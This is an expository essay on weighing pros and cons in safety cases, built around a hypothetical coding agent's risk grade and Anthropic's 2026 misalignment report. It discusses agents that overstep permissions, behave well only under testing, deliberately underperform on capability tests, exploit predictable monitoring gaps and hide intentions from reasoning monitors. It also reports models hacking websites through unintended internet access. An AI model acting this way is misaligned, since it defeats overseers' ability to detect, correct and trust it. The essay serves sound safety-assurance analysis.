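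The company can mostly leave five of the nine questions (3, 4, 7, 8 and 9) until later, because they are about weight. To build the lists, it should first write down the exact conclusion, including the period and the kind of work it covers, and collect every fact that anyone thinks bears on it. It should then check whether each fact, pro or con, is true and relevant. Finally, it should sort the cons by the kind of answer they need and look for missing ones.

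Govier tests whether a consideration is relevant by stating the general principle behind it, with the words "other things being equal", and asking whether that principle is acceptable. For P4, the principle would be that, other things being equal, a model is less likely to do damage if its predecessor did none. That seems acceptable, but Bloomfield and Rushby give an example in which engineers have validated a test oracle, the means of judging whether a test result is correct, against the previous version of a system. The requirements have since changed "a little". Bloomfield and Rushby give the old validation no value unless the engineers know more about how the changes affect the oracle. By that standard, P4 is worth little until the company has listed what changed between the two models.

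### Three kinds of con

Besides direct cons and undercutters there is a third kind, the objection that is best met by adding a condition to the proposal.

Hitchcock's example of the third kind starts from an argument in Govier's textbook that voluntary euthanasia should be legal for terminally ill patients. The pros include relief from unbearable pain, and the cons are the danger of abuse and the chance that someone will find a cure. Hitchcock replies that lawmakers would ordinarily use these two worries to improve the bill rather than weigh them against the pros. Oregon's Death with Dignity Act, under which terminally ill patients can request life-ending medication, has many safeguards of this kind. For example, a second physician must confirm the case, and the patient must repeat the request after a minimum interval and can withdraw it.

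With these safeguards in place, someone who worried about abuse now has to ask whether it is likely under the rules, a narrower worry that evidence can address. Hitchcock finds a similar move in Fred Kauffeld's study of the debates over the United States Constitution in 1787 and 1788. Supporters first replied to objections by saying that the merits outweighed the defects, which persuaded few opponents. The Federalist then asked whether each disputed power was necessary and, if so, whether there were adequate safeguards against its abuse. Hitchcock suggests that weighing may be a last resort. That seems right for a safety grade, at least in that a company that can easily remove a con should do so before arguing that the con is outweighed.

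The company's cons sort like this:

| Con | Kind | Best answer |
|---|---|---|
| C1, the pilot tasks were routine | Undercuts P1 | A condition: use the agent only for routine tasks. Otherwise, give P1 less weight |
| C2, the agent exceeded its permissions in 12 tasks | Counts against a low grade | Narrow the permissions, and weigh what remains |
| C3, the agent said in 30 scenarios that it might be being tested | Undercuts P2 | Better tests. Until then, give P2 less weight |

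An undercutter such as C1 can also be an objection that a condition would meet. If the agent were limited to the kinds of task it did in the pilot, its clean record would again cover the work it was doing. A condition helps less with C2, because narrower permissions would limit the harm from the next overstep but the agent would still have a record of overstepping.

No restriction on how the company uses the agent would resolve C3, because the problem is with the evidence. Dropping the 30 scenarios and relying on the other 370 would be a mistake, because the agent may have had the same suspicion in some of those without mentioning it.

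A condition such as "routine tasks only" needs a definition of routine and someone to enforce it. The argument therefore gains the premise that people will follow the rule, and that premise needs its own evidence. The verdict also has to state the condition, as in "low for routine tasks". The company in the example wants the agent for harder work too, so C1 stays on its list.

### What the clean pilot shows by itself

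Govier's third question, about the strength of a single pro, has a partly mathematical answer for P1. Suppose each task has the same chance *p* of causing serious damage and the tasks are independent. The chance that *n* tasks in a row cause none is then (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

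(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 20,000 clean tasks, the upper bound is 3 in 20,000, or about one task in 6,700. At that rate, the company should expect 15 incidents of serious damage in 100,000 tasks.

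This does not mean that 15 incidents are likely, or that there is a 95% chance of fewer. It means that if the rate were any higher, a pilot this long would have come out clean less than one time in twenty. Lower rates fit the record better, but quite a range of them fit it well:

| Rate of serious damage | Chance of a clean pilot | Expected incidents in 100,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200,000 | 90% | 0.5 |
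| 1 in 50,000 | 67% | 2 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 37% | 5 |
| 1 in 6,700 | 5% | 15 |
| 1 in 2,000 | under 0.01% | 50 |

P1 is therefore excellent evidence that the agent does not cause serious damage as often as once every couple of thousand tasks, but it barely helps the company judge whether to expect 0.5 incidents or 2. To show by testing alone that the rate is at most one in 50,000, the company would need about 150,000 tasks without serious damage, which is more than it plans to run in the six months.

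Even the figure of 15 depends on assumptions. Bloomfield and Rushby work through a case for a system whose reliability claim comes from statistical testing, as in some nuclear applications. The tests must be random and follow the "operational profile", the mix of demands the system will meet in use. C1 is a reason to think the pilot did not. The testers must also be able to recognise a failure, and the software tested must be the software in use. The company should ask whether it would have noticed serious damage during the pilot, because a security hole in the agent's code might do no harm until someone exploits it months later. It should also ask whether the developer has updated the agent since. And if thousands of the tasks were near copies of one another, they were not independent, and the pilot amounted to fewer than 20,000 independent tests.

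Most of these doubts would raise the bound. The bound could fall if nobody checked the agent's changes during the pilot, because the checking in P3 would then be an extra protection that the record does not reflect.

The same rule gives P2 an upper bound of 3 in 400, or 0.75% per scenario. The company can't convert that into a rate per ordinary task unless it knows how much more dangerous its scenarios are than ordinary work.

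### Searching for missing cons

Govier's sixth question is the hardest to answer because it requires finding considerations that the argument leaves out. Govier added two cons to the euthanasia argument, that the law might compromise physicians' role as healers and that patients in severe pain may be unable to decide rationally. Hitchcock then added another, that legalisation might change what society expects of dying patients. If a specialist in argument can miss a con in a short textbook example, a company will probably miss some when it argues for its own product.

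Confirmation bias makes this worse. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, accept it as a valid concern about ordinary assurance cases, in which people judge a purely positive argument. As an example of what it can lead to, Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, cites the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. In the official review, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, and concluded that preparing it with proper skill and care would have prevented the loss.

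Hawkins wants people writing a safety case to look for challenges every time they add a level to the argument. Usually a reviewer does this at the end, when the design is fixed and the writers have spent months collecting support. Independent review still follows, as does monitoring once the system is in use. The writers respond to each challenge in one of five ways: rebut it, change the system or the argument, give grounds for confidence in the doubtful element, show that people will operate the system as assumed, or monitor for signs that the challenge is coming true.

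Hawkins tries this on an insulin pump. The first draft argues that the pump is safe because its makers have dealt with the three hazards in their log: low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. The search then produces several challenges:

- **Someone might modify the pump.** The makers rebut this with tests showing that it is tamper-proof.
- **Hospitals might use it in unplanned ways.** The makers need training records and audits, some of which will not exist until the pump is in use.
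- **The log might be incomplete.** The makers defend the process that produced it and set up a way for users to report new hazards.
- **Earlier pumps had caused allergic reactions.** This hazard was missing from the log, so the makers add it and argue separately that they have dealt with it.

The last of these is the most instructive, because the makers found it in the history of similar products and could not have found it by rereading their own argument. Hawkins would also record defeated challenges in a separate view to keep the main argument uncluttered. The method is sensible, but the pump is a simplified illustration, and Hawkins leaves validation on realistic cases to future work.

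Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method, adds two useful questions about each piece of evidence. Asking whether the evidence would look much the same if the claim were false tends to expose undercutters. Asking what evidence would support the opposite claim tends to expose direct cons. Bloomfield and Rushby also warn that if a completely independent team writes the countercase, its argument may be so different that its objections are irrelevant to the original. They suggest starting from the existing case and turning its claims into doubts.

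Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, divide the search into stages. The company first assembles a team from varied professions. The team attacks its own argument, then colleagues who did not work on it do the same, and finally outsiders do. The team revises the case after each round. Barrett and colleagues cite, as evidence that outsiders help, a review that revealed a missile defence system might launch inadvertently.

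They compare the process to a trial, in which the biases of the prosecution and the defence roughly cancel out. The comparison is too favourable, because a trial has a judge and the defence can usually see the prosecution's evidence, whereas outside reviewers may see only what a developer chooses to show them. Opposite biases also may not be equally strong.

Barrett and colleagues also provide a checklist of common defeaters, covering fallacies, uncertainty about the future, incompleteness and cognitive biases. One check is whether key terms keep the same meaning throughout. The company should check this for "serious damage", which appears in P1, P2 and P4. If the team behind the previous model counted only outages while the pilot team also counted lost data, the term means something different in P4.

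Another of their aids is the pre-mortem, in which people imagine that the safety case has failed and ask for the most likely reason. Someone at the company might answer that the reviewer was overwhelmed. Six months has about 130 working days, so 100,000 tasks come to about 770 a day, and one person working eight hours would have about 37 seconds for each change. The reviewer's workload is therefore a serious undercutter of P3 that nobody had listed. The obvious answer is to add a condition. The company could limit each reviewer to 80 changes a day, which allows six minutes per change and requires ten reviewers.

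### Which doubts to investigate first

A thorough search can produce more doubts than a team can examine at once. Barrett and colleagues propose an order. Doubts about the logic of the argument come first, followed by those that would force the widest changes to the system or the argument, since such changes can make other work obsolete. The team gives each remaining doubt a score:

score = (probability + impact) / effort

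Probability is the chance that the doubt is justified, impact is how much confidence in the top claim would rise if the team refuted the doubt, and effort is the relative amount of work needed to find out. Each is a number between 0 and 1, and a team can give them different weights.

In the worked example, a developer claims that it can detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. One doubt is that past attacks have gone unnoticed for weeks. With illustrative values of 0.75 for probability, 0.08 for impact and 0.6 for effort, this doubt scores 1.38. The other doubt is that staff under pressure to keep the system online might not follow the shutdown procedure. It scores 0.85, with values of 0.65, 0.03 and 0.8 for the same three factors. The team should investigate the doubt about detection first because it has the higher score.

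The order is plausible, but the formula is not very good. Barrett and colleagues notice that the impacts are about ten times smaller than the probabilities, and advise testing how much the choice of weights matters. The underlying problem is that the formula adds probability and impact, so a doubt that is almost certainly justified but has no effect on the conclusion would still get a high score. Multiplying them would avoid this. In the example, it would keep the same order, but the first doubt would score about four times as much as the second instead of 1.6 times.

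The probabilities are also uncertain. Barrett and colleagues asked language models to play a panel of experts and estimate how likely each doubt is to be justified. The estimates varied by only a few percentage points over ten runs, so the method is repeatable, but it may not be accurate.

For a short list, common sense may work as well as a formula. Checking what "serious damage" meant to each team would take the company an afternoon and could affect three of its four pros, so it should come first on any reasonable ranking.

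### Defeaters proposed by language models

Language models can also generate the doubts. In *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, Viger, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tested this on two industrial assurance cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. Eliminative argumentation builds confidence in a claim by removing doubts about it, which are called defeaters. The models produced 171 defeaters, and the developers of the two cases confirmed 25% of them (about 43) as reasonable doubts or errors in the argument.

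Viger (2025), in a talk also titled *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, reported that about 52% of the defeaters were specific about what the problem was, where it lay and why it mattered, and only about 5% were irrelevant or incoherent beyond repair. In a separate study, eight practitioners used the tool while developing assurance cases and added about 32% of its suggestions. About 23% of the defeaters in that study came only from the practitioners and about 30% only from the model.

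The experts who rated the suggestions disagreed, so the quality of the suggestions is hard to judge. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) reanalysed the ratings of two reviewers, who had scored the "what", "where" and "why" of each defeater from 0 to 2. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. The values ranged from −0.024 to 0.442. The lowest was for the "why" in the cruise control case, where the reviewers agreed on 42 of 75 defeaters (56%), compared with 57% expected by chance. Chance agreement was high because both reviewers had given most of the defeaters the top score. Even so, a company should not discard a proposed defeater because one reviewer rated it poorly.

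Rohlinger and colleagues respond by training software to do the rating, and report that its ratings match the experts' scores well. But those scores mostly reflect how specific a defeater is, and a specific defeater can still be wrong.

Viger argues that the model's errors are fairly harmless here, since an invented defeater creates false doubt and at worst makes people overcautious. Graydon and Lehman (2025), two NASA researchers, are much more sceptical in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*. They found 14 works on using language models for assurance arguments and concluded that none had shown that the idea works. Several studies had checked whether a model could reproduce defeaters that people had already found, but the example cases were older than the models and might have been in their training data. Graydon and Lehman also warn that supervising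 a model is a different task from thinking up doubts, that nobody knows how well engineers do the supervising, and that the tool may tempt engineers to skip the thinking.

Viger's user study partly answers this, because practitioners found some suggestions worth adding. But a study of eight people can't show whether they would have done as well with a good checklist, which is the comparison Graydon and Lehman ask for. Models have improved a lot since 2024, so current ones would probably find more. The worry about supervision remains, and may grow if engineers start to trust the tool. It seems reasonable for the company to use a model, provided that its staff write their own list first and don't count it as a pro when the model finds nothing.

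### When to stop

Nobody can show that a list of cons is complete, so the search for them needs another stopping rule. Assurance 2.0 requires every doubt to be either answered or consciously accepted. This requirement can serve as the stopping rule, and Barrett and colleagues treat a safety case as incomplete until the team has met it. Hawkins says that authors should look for challenges that could really threaten the argument, and that it is acceptable to find none at a given level.

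These rules settle what to do with the doubts on the list, but they don't help much with the ones nobody has found. Two people can roughly estimate how many are missing by searching separately. Suppose one finds ten cons, the other finds eight, and four are on both lists. The second person found four of the first person's ten, or 40%. If the second person's eight are also 40% of all the cons, the total is about 20. Together the two people have found 14, so about six are missing. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. The estimate will be too low if both searchers tend to overlook the same things, which is likely if they work for the same company.

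A graded verdict makes it a little easier to decide when to stop looking for cons, because only a con large enough to change the grade matters. The company could ask what would have to be true for the risk to be "moderate" and check whether anyone has looked for it. If every listed doubt has an answer or a named person who accepted it, and an outsider's search finds nothing that would change the grade, further searching probably isn't worthwhile. The search can also end early if it finds one con serious enough to rule out "low".

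Hawkins would reopen the search when contrary evidence appears or when the system or its use changes. For the company, that might be an update to the agent, a new kind of task, or a thirteenth overstep that does some harm.

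## Checking that the considerations are separate

A list of true and relevant pros can still look stronger than it is. Two entries may state the same fact, several may depend on one assumption, or one may change how much another matters. In each case, the company would get the wrong total if it weighed each pro alone and added up the results.

### Facts counted twice

Suppose someone at the company proposes a fifth pro, that users reported no outages during the pilot. P1 already implies that there were none, because an outage would have counted as serious damage. A simple test is whether someone who knew P1 for certain could still learn anything from the new item, and here they couldn't. The users' reports may still be useful as a check that the pilot record is accurate, but then they should be listed as support for P1 rather than as a separate pro.

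Double counting is harder to spot when a sign and a cause overlap. For example, the reviewer in P3 might stop nine in ten dangerous changes. If someone also reviewed the changes during the pilot, the pilot's upper bound of 15 incidents already includes the effect of reviewing, so cutting it to 1.5 would count that effect twice.

Outside reviews need the same care. Jurkovic and colleagues wrote METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment argument solely from the company's internal version of the report. The review is a separate check on the reasoning, but Anthropic's report is still the only source for any fact about the models or the monitoring.

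### Likelihood ratios and the weight of evidence

To see how much a shared assumption matters, we need a measure of how strongly a piece of evidence supports a hypothesis. The likelihood ratio is such a measure, because it is the number by which the evidence multiplies the odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The statistician I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War, used the term "weight of evidence" for the logarithm of this ratio. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the weights of separate pieces of evidence can simply be added. Turing's unit for them was the ban, and a tenth of a ban is a deciban:

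weight in decibans = 10 × log₁₀(likelihood ratio)

The company can try this on P1 and P2. The hypothesis is that the agent has a harmful disposition, meaning a tendency to do serious damage when it gets the chance. (The rule of three was applied to a different problem, a fault that occurs at random.) The figures that follow are invented. Suppose the company starts with a 5% chance that the hypothesis is true, or odds of 19 to 1 against, before seeing any results. It treats the whole pilot as one test and the 400 scenarios as another. A harmless agent always passes both, while a harmful agent passes each 20% of the time, perhaps because no good opportunity came up.

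A harmless agent is then five times as likely as a harmful one to pass each test, so each pass has a weight of about 7 decibans. If the tests are independent given the agent's disposition, two passes raise the odds that it is harmless to 19 × 5 × 5 = 475 to 1, which leaves a 0.2% chance that it is harmful. In decibans, the sum is 12.8 + 7 + 7 = 26.8.

The calculation requires the two results to be independent given the disposition. Once you know the agent is harmful, learning that it passed one test should not change your estimate of whether it will pass the other. The results may well be correlated overall, though, since harmless agents pass both.

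### What a shared assumption costs

Now suppose that 15% of harmful agents behave well whenever someone tests them, and the rest pass each test 5.9% of the time. Harmful agents as a group still pass each test 20% of the time (0.15 + 0.85 × 0.059), so either test alone is exactly as good as before. But the chance that a harmful agent passes both is now

0.15 + 0.85 × 0.059² ≈ 0.153

instead of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The likelihood ratio for the two passes together is therefore about 6.5 instead of 25, and the odds are only 124 to 1. That is a 0.8% chance that the agent is harmful, about four times the earlier figure.

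Nearly all of the loss is in the second test. A harmful agent that has passed the pilot is probably one of those that behave well under testing, so it has a 76% chance of passing the scenarios too. The second pass multiplies the odds by 1.3 instead of 5, and its weight is about 1.2 decibans instead of 7. More tests of the same sort would hardly help:

| Clean tests | Odds against harm if independent | Odds if 15% of harmful agents hide |
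|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 to 1 | 95 to 1 |
| 2 | 475 to 1 | 124 to 1 |
| 3 | 2,375 to 1 | 127 to 1 |
| 10 | about 186 million to 1 | 127 to 1 |

The ceiling of 127 to 1 is 19 divided by 0.15. Nobody has a good figure for the share of harmful agents that would hide, but the agent's remarks about being tested (C3) are a reason not to set it at zero. If that share were 20%, every harmful agent that passed one test would pass the other, and P2 would add nothing to P1.

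To test for a shared assumption, you can imagine that the agent is harmful but passed the pilot anyway, and ask whether this makes you more confident that it would pass the scenarios too. If it does, something could mislead you about both results, and the next step is to work out what. It could be deception, but a security hole in the agent's code would also leave both records clean if neither team would have noticed it.

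The company would gain more from evidence or protection that could fail only for a different reason. For example, removing the agent's access to a database would probably help more than a third round of tests, because even an agent that behaves well only when watched can't delete a database it can't access.

### Two-legged safety arguments

Engineers have thought about this problem for decades, because they sometimes support one claim about critical software with two different arguments. For example, a British defence standard suggested combining a logical proof with statistical testing. Bloomfield and Littlewood's *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* compares the idea to the proverbs about two heads and eggs in one basket. Engineers hope that if one argument, or "leg", is unsound, the other will still hold.

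Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, built a mathematical model of how much a second argument, or "leg", increases confidence in a safety claim. In their example, the claim is that a safety system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. For the testing leg, engineers run the system many times without a failure, relying on a test oracle to recognise failures. For the verification leg, they prove that the system meets its written specification, relying on the specification being correct. These two assumptions are likely to fail together, since someone who misunderstands what the system should do may get both the specification and the oracle wrong.

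In one reasonably plausible example, the second leg cut the doubt to a third of what it had been. That gain is smaller than simply multiplying the doubts would suggest. If each leg alone justified 90% confidence, multiplying the two 10% doubts would leave 1% doubt, or 99% confidence. Littlewood and Wright would be sceptical of that figure unless the legs were shown to be independent, and engineers who built diverse systems found independence extremely elusive.

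They also found that a completely favourable second leg can lower confidence. They assume, cautiously, that any system will pass verification if the specification is wrong. If the specification is right and the verifiers make no mistakes, only a perfect system will pass. A system with one extremely rare fault would satisfy the claim but fail verification. Passing therefore means that either the system is perfect or the specification is wrong, and if perfect systems are rare, a wrong specification may be the more likely explanation.

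In an invented example, 900 of 1,000 systems have a correct specification and a correct oracle, and the other 100 have neither. Testing with a correct oracle catches every dangerous system, while testing with a wrong one passes every system.

| Specification and oracle | System | Number | Pass testing | Pass both legs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Perfect | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Correct | Very rare faults | 810 | 810 | 0 |
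| Correct | Dangerous | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Very rare faults | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Dangerous | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| | **Share that is dangerous** | 8.5% | 4.2% | 28% |

The chance that a system is dangerous is about 4% after testing alone, but 28% after testing and a successful proof. It rises because the proof rules out the 810 good but imperfect systems, and most of those left have a wrong specification. Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether real experts judging real systems would ever hold beliefs that produce this effect.

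The company should be wary of a result that is better than it should be. Suppose its 400 scenarios were so hard that even a well-meaning agent should have done damage in a few of them by mistake. A perfect score would then be some evidence that the scoring had missed damage, and if the pilot team used the same scoring, P1 would count for less too. The company should ask the people who designed the scenarios how many failures they expected, though asking before the tests would have been better.

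### Considerations that change one another's force

Even when two considerations have different sources and share no assumption, their combined weight may not be the sum of their separate weights. Shelly Kagan made this point about ethics in *The Additive Fallacy* (1988). Philosophers often test whether a factor matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that factor. In a pair of cases from James Rachels, one man drowns his young cousin for an inheritance. Another plans to do the same, but his cousin starts drowning by accident and he watches him die. The two seem equally bad, so Rachels concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting someone die.

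Kagan objected that this kind of inference assumes that each factor makes its own fixed contribution and that the contributions add up. If factors combine in another way, one of them may make no difference in one case and a large difference in another. When numbers are multiplied, for instance, changing one has no effect if another is zero. Some philosophers go further and hold that the same fact can be a pro in one case and a con in another, a view called holism about reasons.

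Safety factors often multiply. A reviewer who stops nine in ten dangerous changes prevents, on average, 18 if the agent proposes 20, 1.8 if it proposes two, and none if it proposes none. P3 therefore has no fixed weight that the company could add to the others. If the company tried a week without review and saw no damage, it still couldn't conclude that review is useless, because the agent may have proposed nothing dangerous that week.

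Researchers who design formal systems of argument for computers study a related problem, called the problem of accrual, of how a program should combine several arguments for the same conclusion. In *A Study of Accrual of Arguments* (2005), Henry Prakken discusses someone deciding whether to go jogging. Heat and rain are each a reason not to go, but rain on a hot day can be refreshing, so the two together may be a weaker reason to stay at home than either alone.

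Prakken sets three conditions for a good account of accrual, the combining of reasons. First, it should allow a combination to be weaker than its parts. Second, once a program has combined the reasons, it should stop counting them individually. Third, a flawed reason should drop out of the combination while the sound ones remain. The general idea is to treat a combination as a new argument that needs its own assessment. For example, the separate strengths of "it is hot" and "it is raining" don't determine the strength of the pair.

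Safeguards can interact, as heat and rain do. Two reviewers may catch fewer dangerous changes than one if each assumes that the other has checked properly. In the coding-agent example, P1 may weaken P3, because someone who has approved thousands of harmless changes is likely to read the next one less carefully. The four pros form only six pairs, so the company can check each pair for such interactions by asking how much each pro would be worth if the other were false and if it were true.

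After these checks, the company should merge P1 and P2 into one entry, "the agent behaved well under observation", with a likelihood ratio nearer 6.5 than 25 on the invented figures. P3 stays separate, provided nobody has already counted it in the pilot and the reviewer has time to do the job. P4 concerns another model, but it is also partly a record of observed good behaviour, so it isn't fully separate from the merged entry.

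### Anthropic's misalignment argument of August 2026

Anthropic built the misalignment part of its August 2026 risk report around eight claims. Misalignment is "pervasive" if it occurs across a broad range of inputs, so that training or testing should reveal it, and "context-dependent" if it appears only in conditions narrow enough for testers to miss. It is "known" if the company has reason to think its models have it. Claim 1 concerns "covert capabilities", roughly a model's ability to undermine the oversight its developer relies on. The second column below is an assessment of how much each claim depends on Claim 1.

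| Claim | What it needs from Claim 1 |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Some: the misbehaviour people have seen must be a fair guide to the rest |
| 3. Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | A lot: people would have seen signs of it |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is low | A lot, for the same reason |
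| 5. Anthropic would probably prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | A lot: monitors must catch attempts |
| 6. It is somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment | A lot: someone must notice in time |
| 7. The threat modelling is sufficient | Some: part of the case is that Anthropic would detect the dangers it lists |
| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Little, if the engineer is a person |

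Four of the other seven claims depend heavily on the first, and two more depend on it in part. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic concedes many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. Anthropic also lists as a limitation of the argument that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

Anthropic supports Claim 3 with four subclaims, based on experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave, the way the current models were trained, and the alignment assessment. Two of the subclaims conclude that the misalignment in question is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely", but Claim 3 itself concludes that it is "very unlikely". This stronger conclusion depends on combining the four subclaims, which strengthen one another only to the extent that they are separate.

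In the coding-agent example, four reasons with a likelihood ratio of 5 each would multiply the odds by 625 if they were independent. If 15% of misaligned models could fake the evidence for all four, the factor would be less than 7. The subclaims are probably not that closely linked. Earlier models were less capable and so presumably worse at hiding misalignment, which makes their good record less likely to be the result of deception. But because the new models are more capable, that record is also a weaker guide to how they will behave.

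The evidence for Claim 1, as Mowshowitz describes it, is that models did poorly in tests of reasoning opaquely, keeping things out of their written reasoning and disguising their actions. But a model good at concealment might do poorly on purpose. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic accepts that models could underperform in this way, and that they may understand both their tests and their monitoring better than researchers believe. This single undercutter would then weaken both the evidence for Claim 1 and the safeguards that depend on it. It is some reassurance that, if the ability to hide develops gradually, earlier models should have shown signs of it before any could conceal it. But Anthropic warns that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

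Claim 5 contains a similar dependence. Part of the argument is that a model would have to try many times to cause a catastrophe, and that monitors would catch at least one attempt. One of the monitors covers a 25% sample of potentially impactful actions in common coding tools. If the sampling were random and each attempt separate, ten attempts would all fall outside the sample only about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰). But the company acknowledges that a sufficiently aware model could predict some of the gaps in its monitoring. If the model acted only in those gaps, repeated attempts would not increase its chance of being caught.

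A model that hides nothing can still do harm unnoticed if nobody is checking. Mowshowitz points to an evaluation in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only in a later review, prompted by events at OpenAI. Claims 3 to 6 therefore share a second assumption, that people and monitors look in the right places. Claim 1 could be true even if they don't.

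For each type of misalignment, Anthropic multiplies three quantities: the probability that it occurs, the harm to expect if it does, and the fraction of that harm that nobody prevents. The multiplication is valid if Anthropic estimates each later quantity taking the earlier ones as given. For Claim 6, that means assuming that severe, pervasive misalignment exists and that all the testing missed it. Mowshowitz rejects the claim on the ground that a company that had missed the problem would be unlikely to have prevented the harm. Anthropic makes some allowance for this by saying "somewhat likely" in Claim 6 and "likely" in Claim 5. Mowshowitz is right to judge the claim on that assumption, but it is hard to say whether Anthropic's allowance is large enough.

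The report also contains a possible case of accrual. Reading a model's written reasoning helps catch bad intentions, and training a model not to misbehave is also useful. But if developers train against what they find in the reasoning, the model may learn to leave its intentions out of it. Mowshowitz raises this worry about the monitoring and notes that Anthropic disclosed exposing its models' reasoning to grading pressure in training. The two measures together could then be worth less than either alone, which would weaken Claim 1.

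Anthropic raised its overall grade from "very low" to "low" because of greater uncertainty, but because Claim 1 is uncertain, the company also needs some protections that would work even if the claim were false. One candidate is keeping models in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments, because a sound sandbox confines a deceptive model as well as an honest one. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic says its sandboxes might be misconfigured, but this weakness is separate from Claim 1, and engineers can look for it without having to trust the model.

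## Weighing considerations without a general rule

After those checks, the company has three considerations in favour of a low grade: the agent's good behaviour under observation, the human check and the previous model's record. The consideration against it is the 12 tasks in which the agent exceeded its permissions. No rule determines how much each of these counts, so someone has to judge that and be able to answer a colleague who disagrees.

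### Hefting

Wellman rejected the image of a balance with the pros in one pan and the cons in the other, because it suggests a mechanical process that gives everyone the same reading. Wellman thought a better image was lifting objects by hand to feel which is heavier. This allows comparisons without units and leaves the judgement to the person lifting.

Although this seems to make weights a private matter, Thomas Fischer argues in *Wellman And Govier On Weighing Considerations In Conductive Pro And Contra Arguments* that they are not. If a band of about forty people all lift the same objects and sort them into a few groups, from very light to very heavy, strong people will find most of the objects light and frail people will find most of them heavy. But everyone knows this and allows for it, and the common standard becomes what people of average strength find heavy. Weights judged by lifting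 are therefore rough, but people can share and correct them. Fischer would sort premises in the same way, from very weak to very strong, and let anyone who disagrees with where a premise is placed argue about it. Fischer would not attach numbers to the groups, since the choice of numbers can decide the verdict.

As further support, Fischer cites research on an "approximate number sense", which lets people see which supermarket queue is longest without counting. But people can check that judgement by counting, just as they can check a weight hefted by hand with a scale. We trust hefting because it mostly agrees with scales. Wellman admitted that reasons have no such scale. Someone who doubts their weighing of reasons can only think it through again, and Possin quotes Wellman as calling that check "notoriously unreliable".

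The gap is smaller for some of the company's judgements than for others. If its staff feel that the reviewer would stop most dangerous changes, they can roughly check this by planting some and counting how many get through. But they can't test by experiment whether 0.2 expected incidents should count as "low".

In *Conductivism*, Vilanova Arias (2024) defends hefting on different grounds, arguing that reasons have no absolute weight and that we find out how heavy a pro is only by setting cons against it. On this view, people learn to weigh reasons from childhood by attacking and defending opinions, so the skill comes from practice, not theory. That seems right about everyday arguments, but skills need feedback. People who grade AI systems get very little of it, because serious damage is rare and a year without any is weak evidence that a system is safe.

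### Franklin's two columns

A much older method tries to make hefting more orderly. The chemist Joseph Priestley had asked for advice on an important decision, and Benjamin Franklin's 1772 letter to Joseph Priestley explains how to decide without saying what to decide. Franklin thought that hard cases are hard mainly because the reasons are never all in mind at once. One set comes forward, then another, and our inclination changes with them. The remedy goes like this:

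1. Divide a sheet of paper into two columns, one for pros and one for cons.
2. Over three or four days, note down each reason as it occurs to you.
3. Strike out reasons that balance. One pro may cancel one con, or it may take two cons to cancel it.
4. See which column still has something in it.
5. Wait another day or two, and decide if nothing important has come up.

Making a list and waiting deal well with the trouble Franklin describes. Cancelling is also easier than assigning weights, because you only have to notice when two considerations are about equal.

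Cancelling reasons against each other suits Priestley's kind of question better than the company's. Suppose the staff strike out the oversteps (C2) against the human check (P3). The agent's good behaviour and the previous model's record are left over, so the pros outweigh the cons. Any remainder is enough to decide whether to do something, but a grade depends on the remainder's size. A small one might support "moderate", while a large one supported "low". A reader who saw only the remainder would also think that nothing counted against the agent. Finally, the method assumes that each reason keeps the same weight whatever the other reasons are, which the previous section gave grounds to doubt.

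### Govier's range of exceptions

Govier's method for judging the strength of a single reason starts, like her test of relevance, from the general principle behind the reason, qualified by "other things being equal". You then ask how often other things are not equal. The narrower the range of exceptions to the principle, the stronger the reason.

One argument for legalising euthanasia is that it would cut social costs. This assumes that, other things being equal, society should legalise whatever cuts social costs. Exceptions are easy to find. Closing schools for the blind or ending pensions for everyone over eighty would save money, but few people would support either. Govier concludes that cutting costs is a weak reason to legalise euthanasia and that relieving unbearable pain is a fairly strong one.

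The German philosopher Harald Wohlrapp questions whether exceptions to a general principle can be counted. Because the principle leaves out the details of any situation, you can produce as many exceptions as you like by supplying different details. Fischer replies that we should count cases, not kinds of exception. Nobody keeps a tally of the times a parliament has declined to save money, but people who have lived in a society know that this happens constantly and that their society rarely leaves someone in agony to save money.

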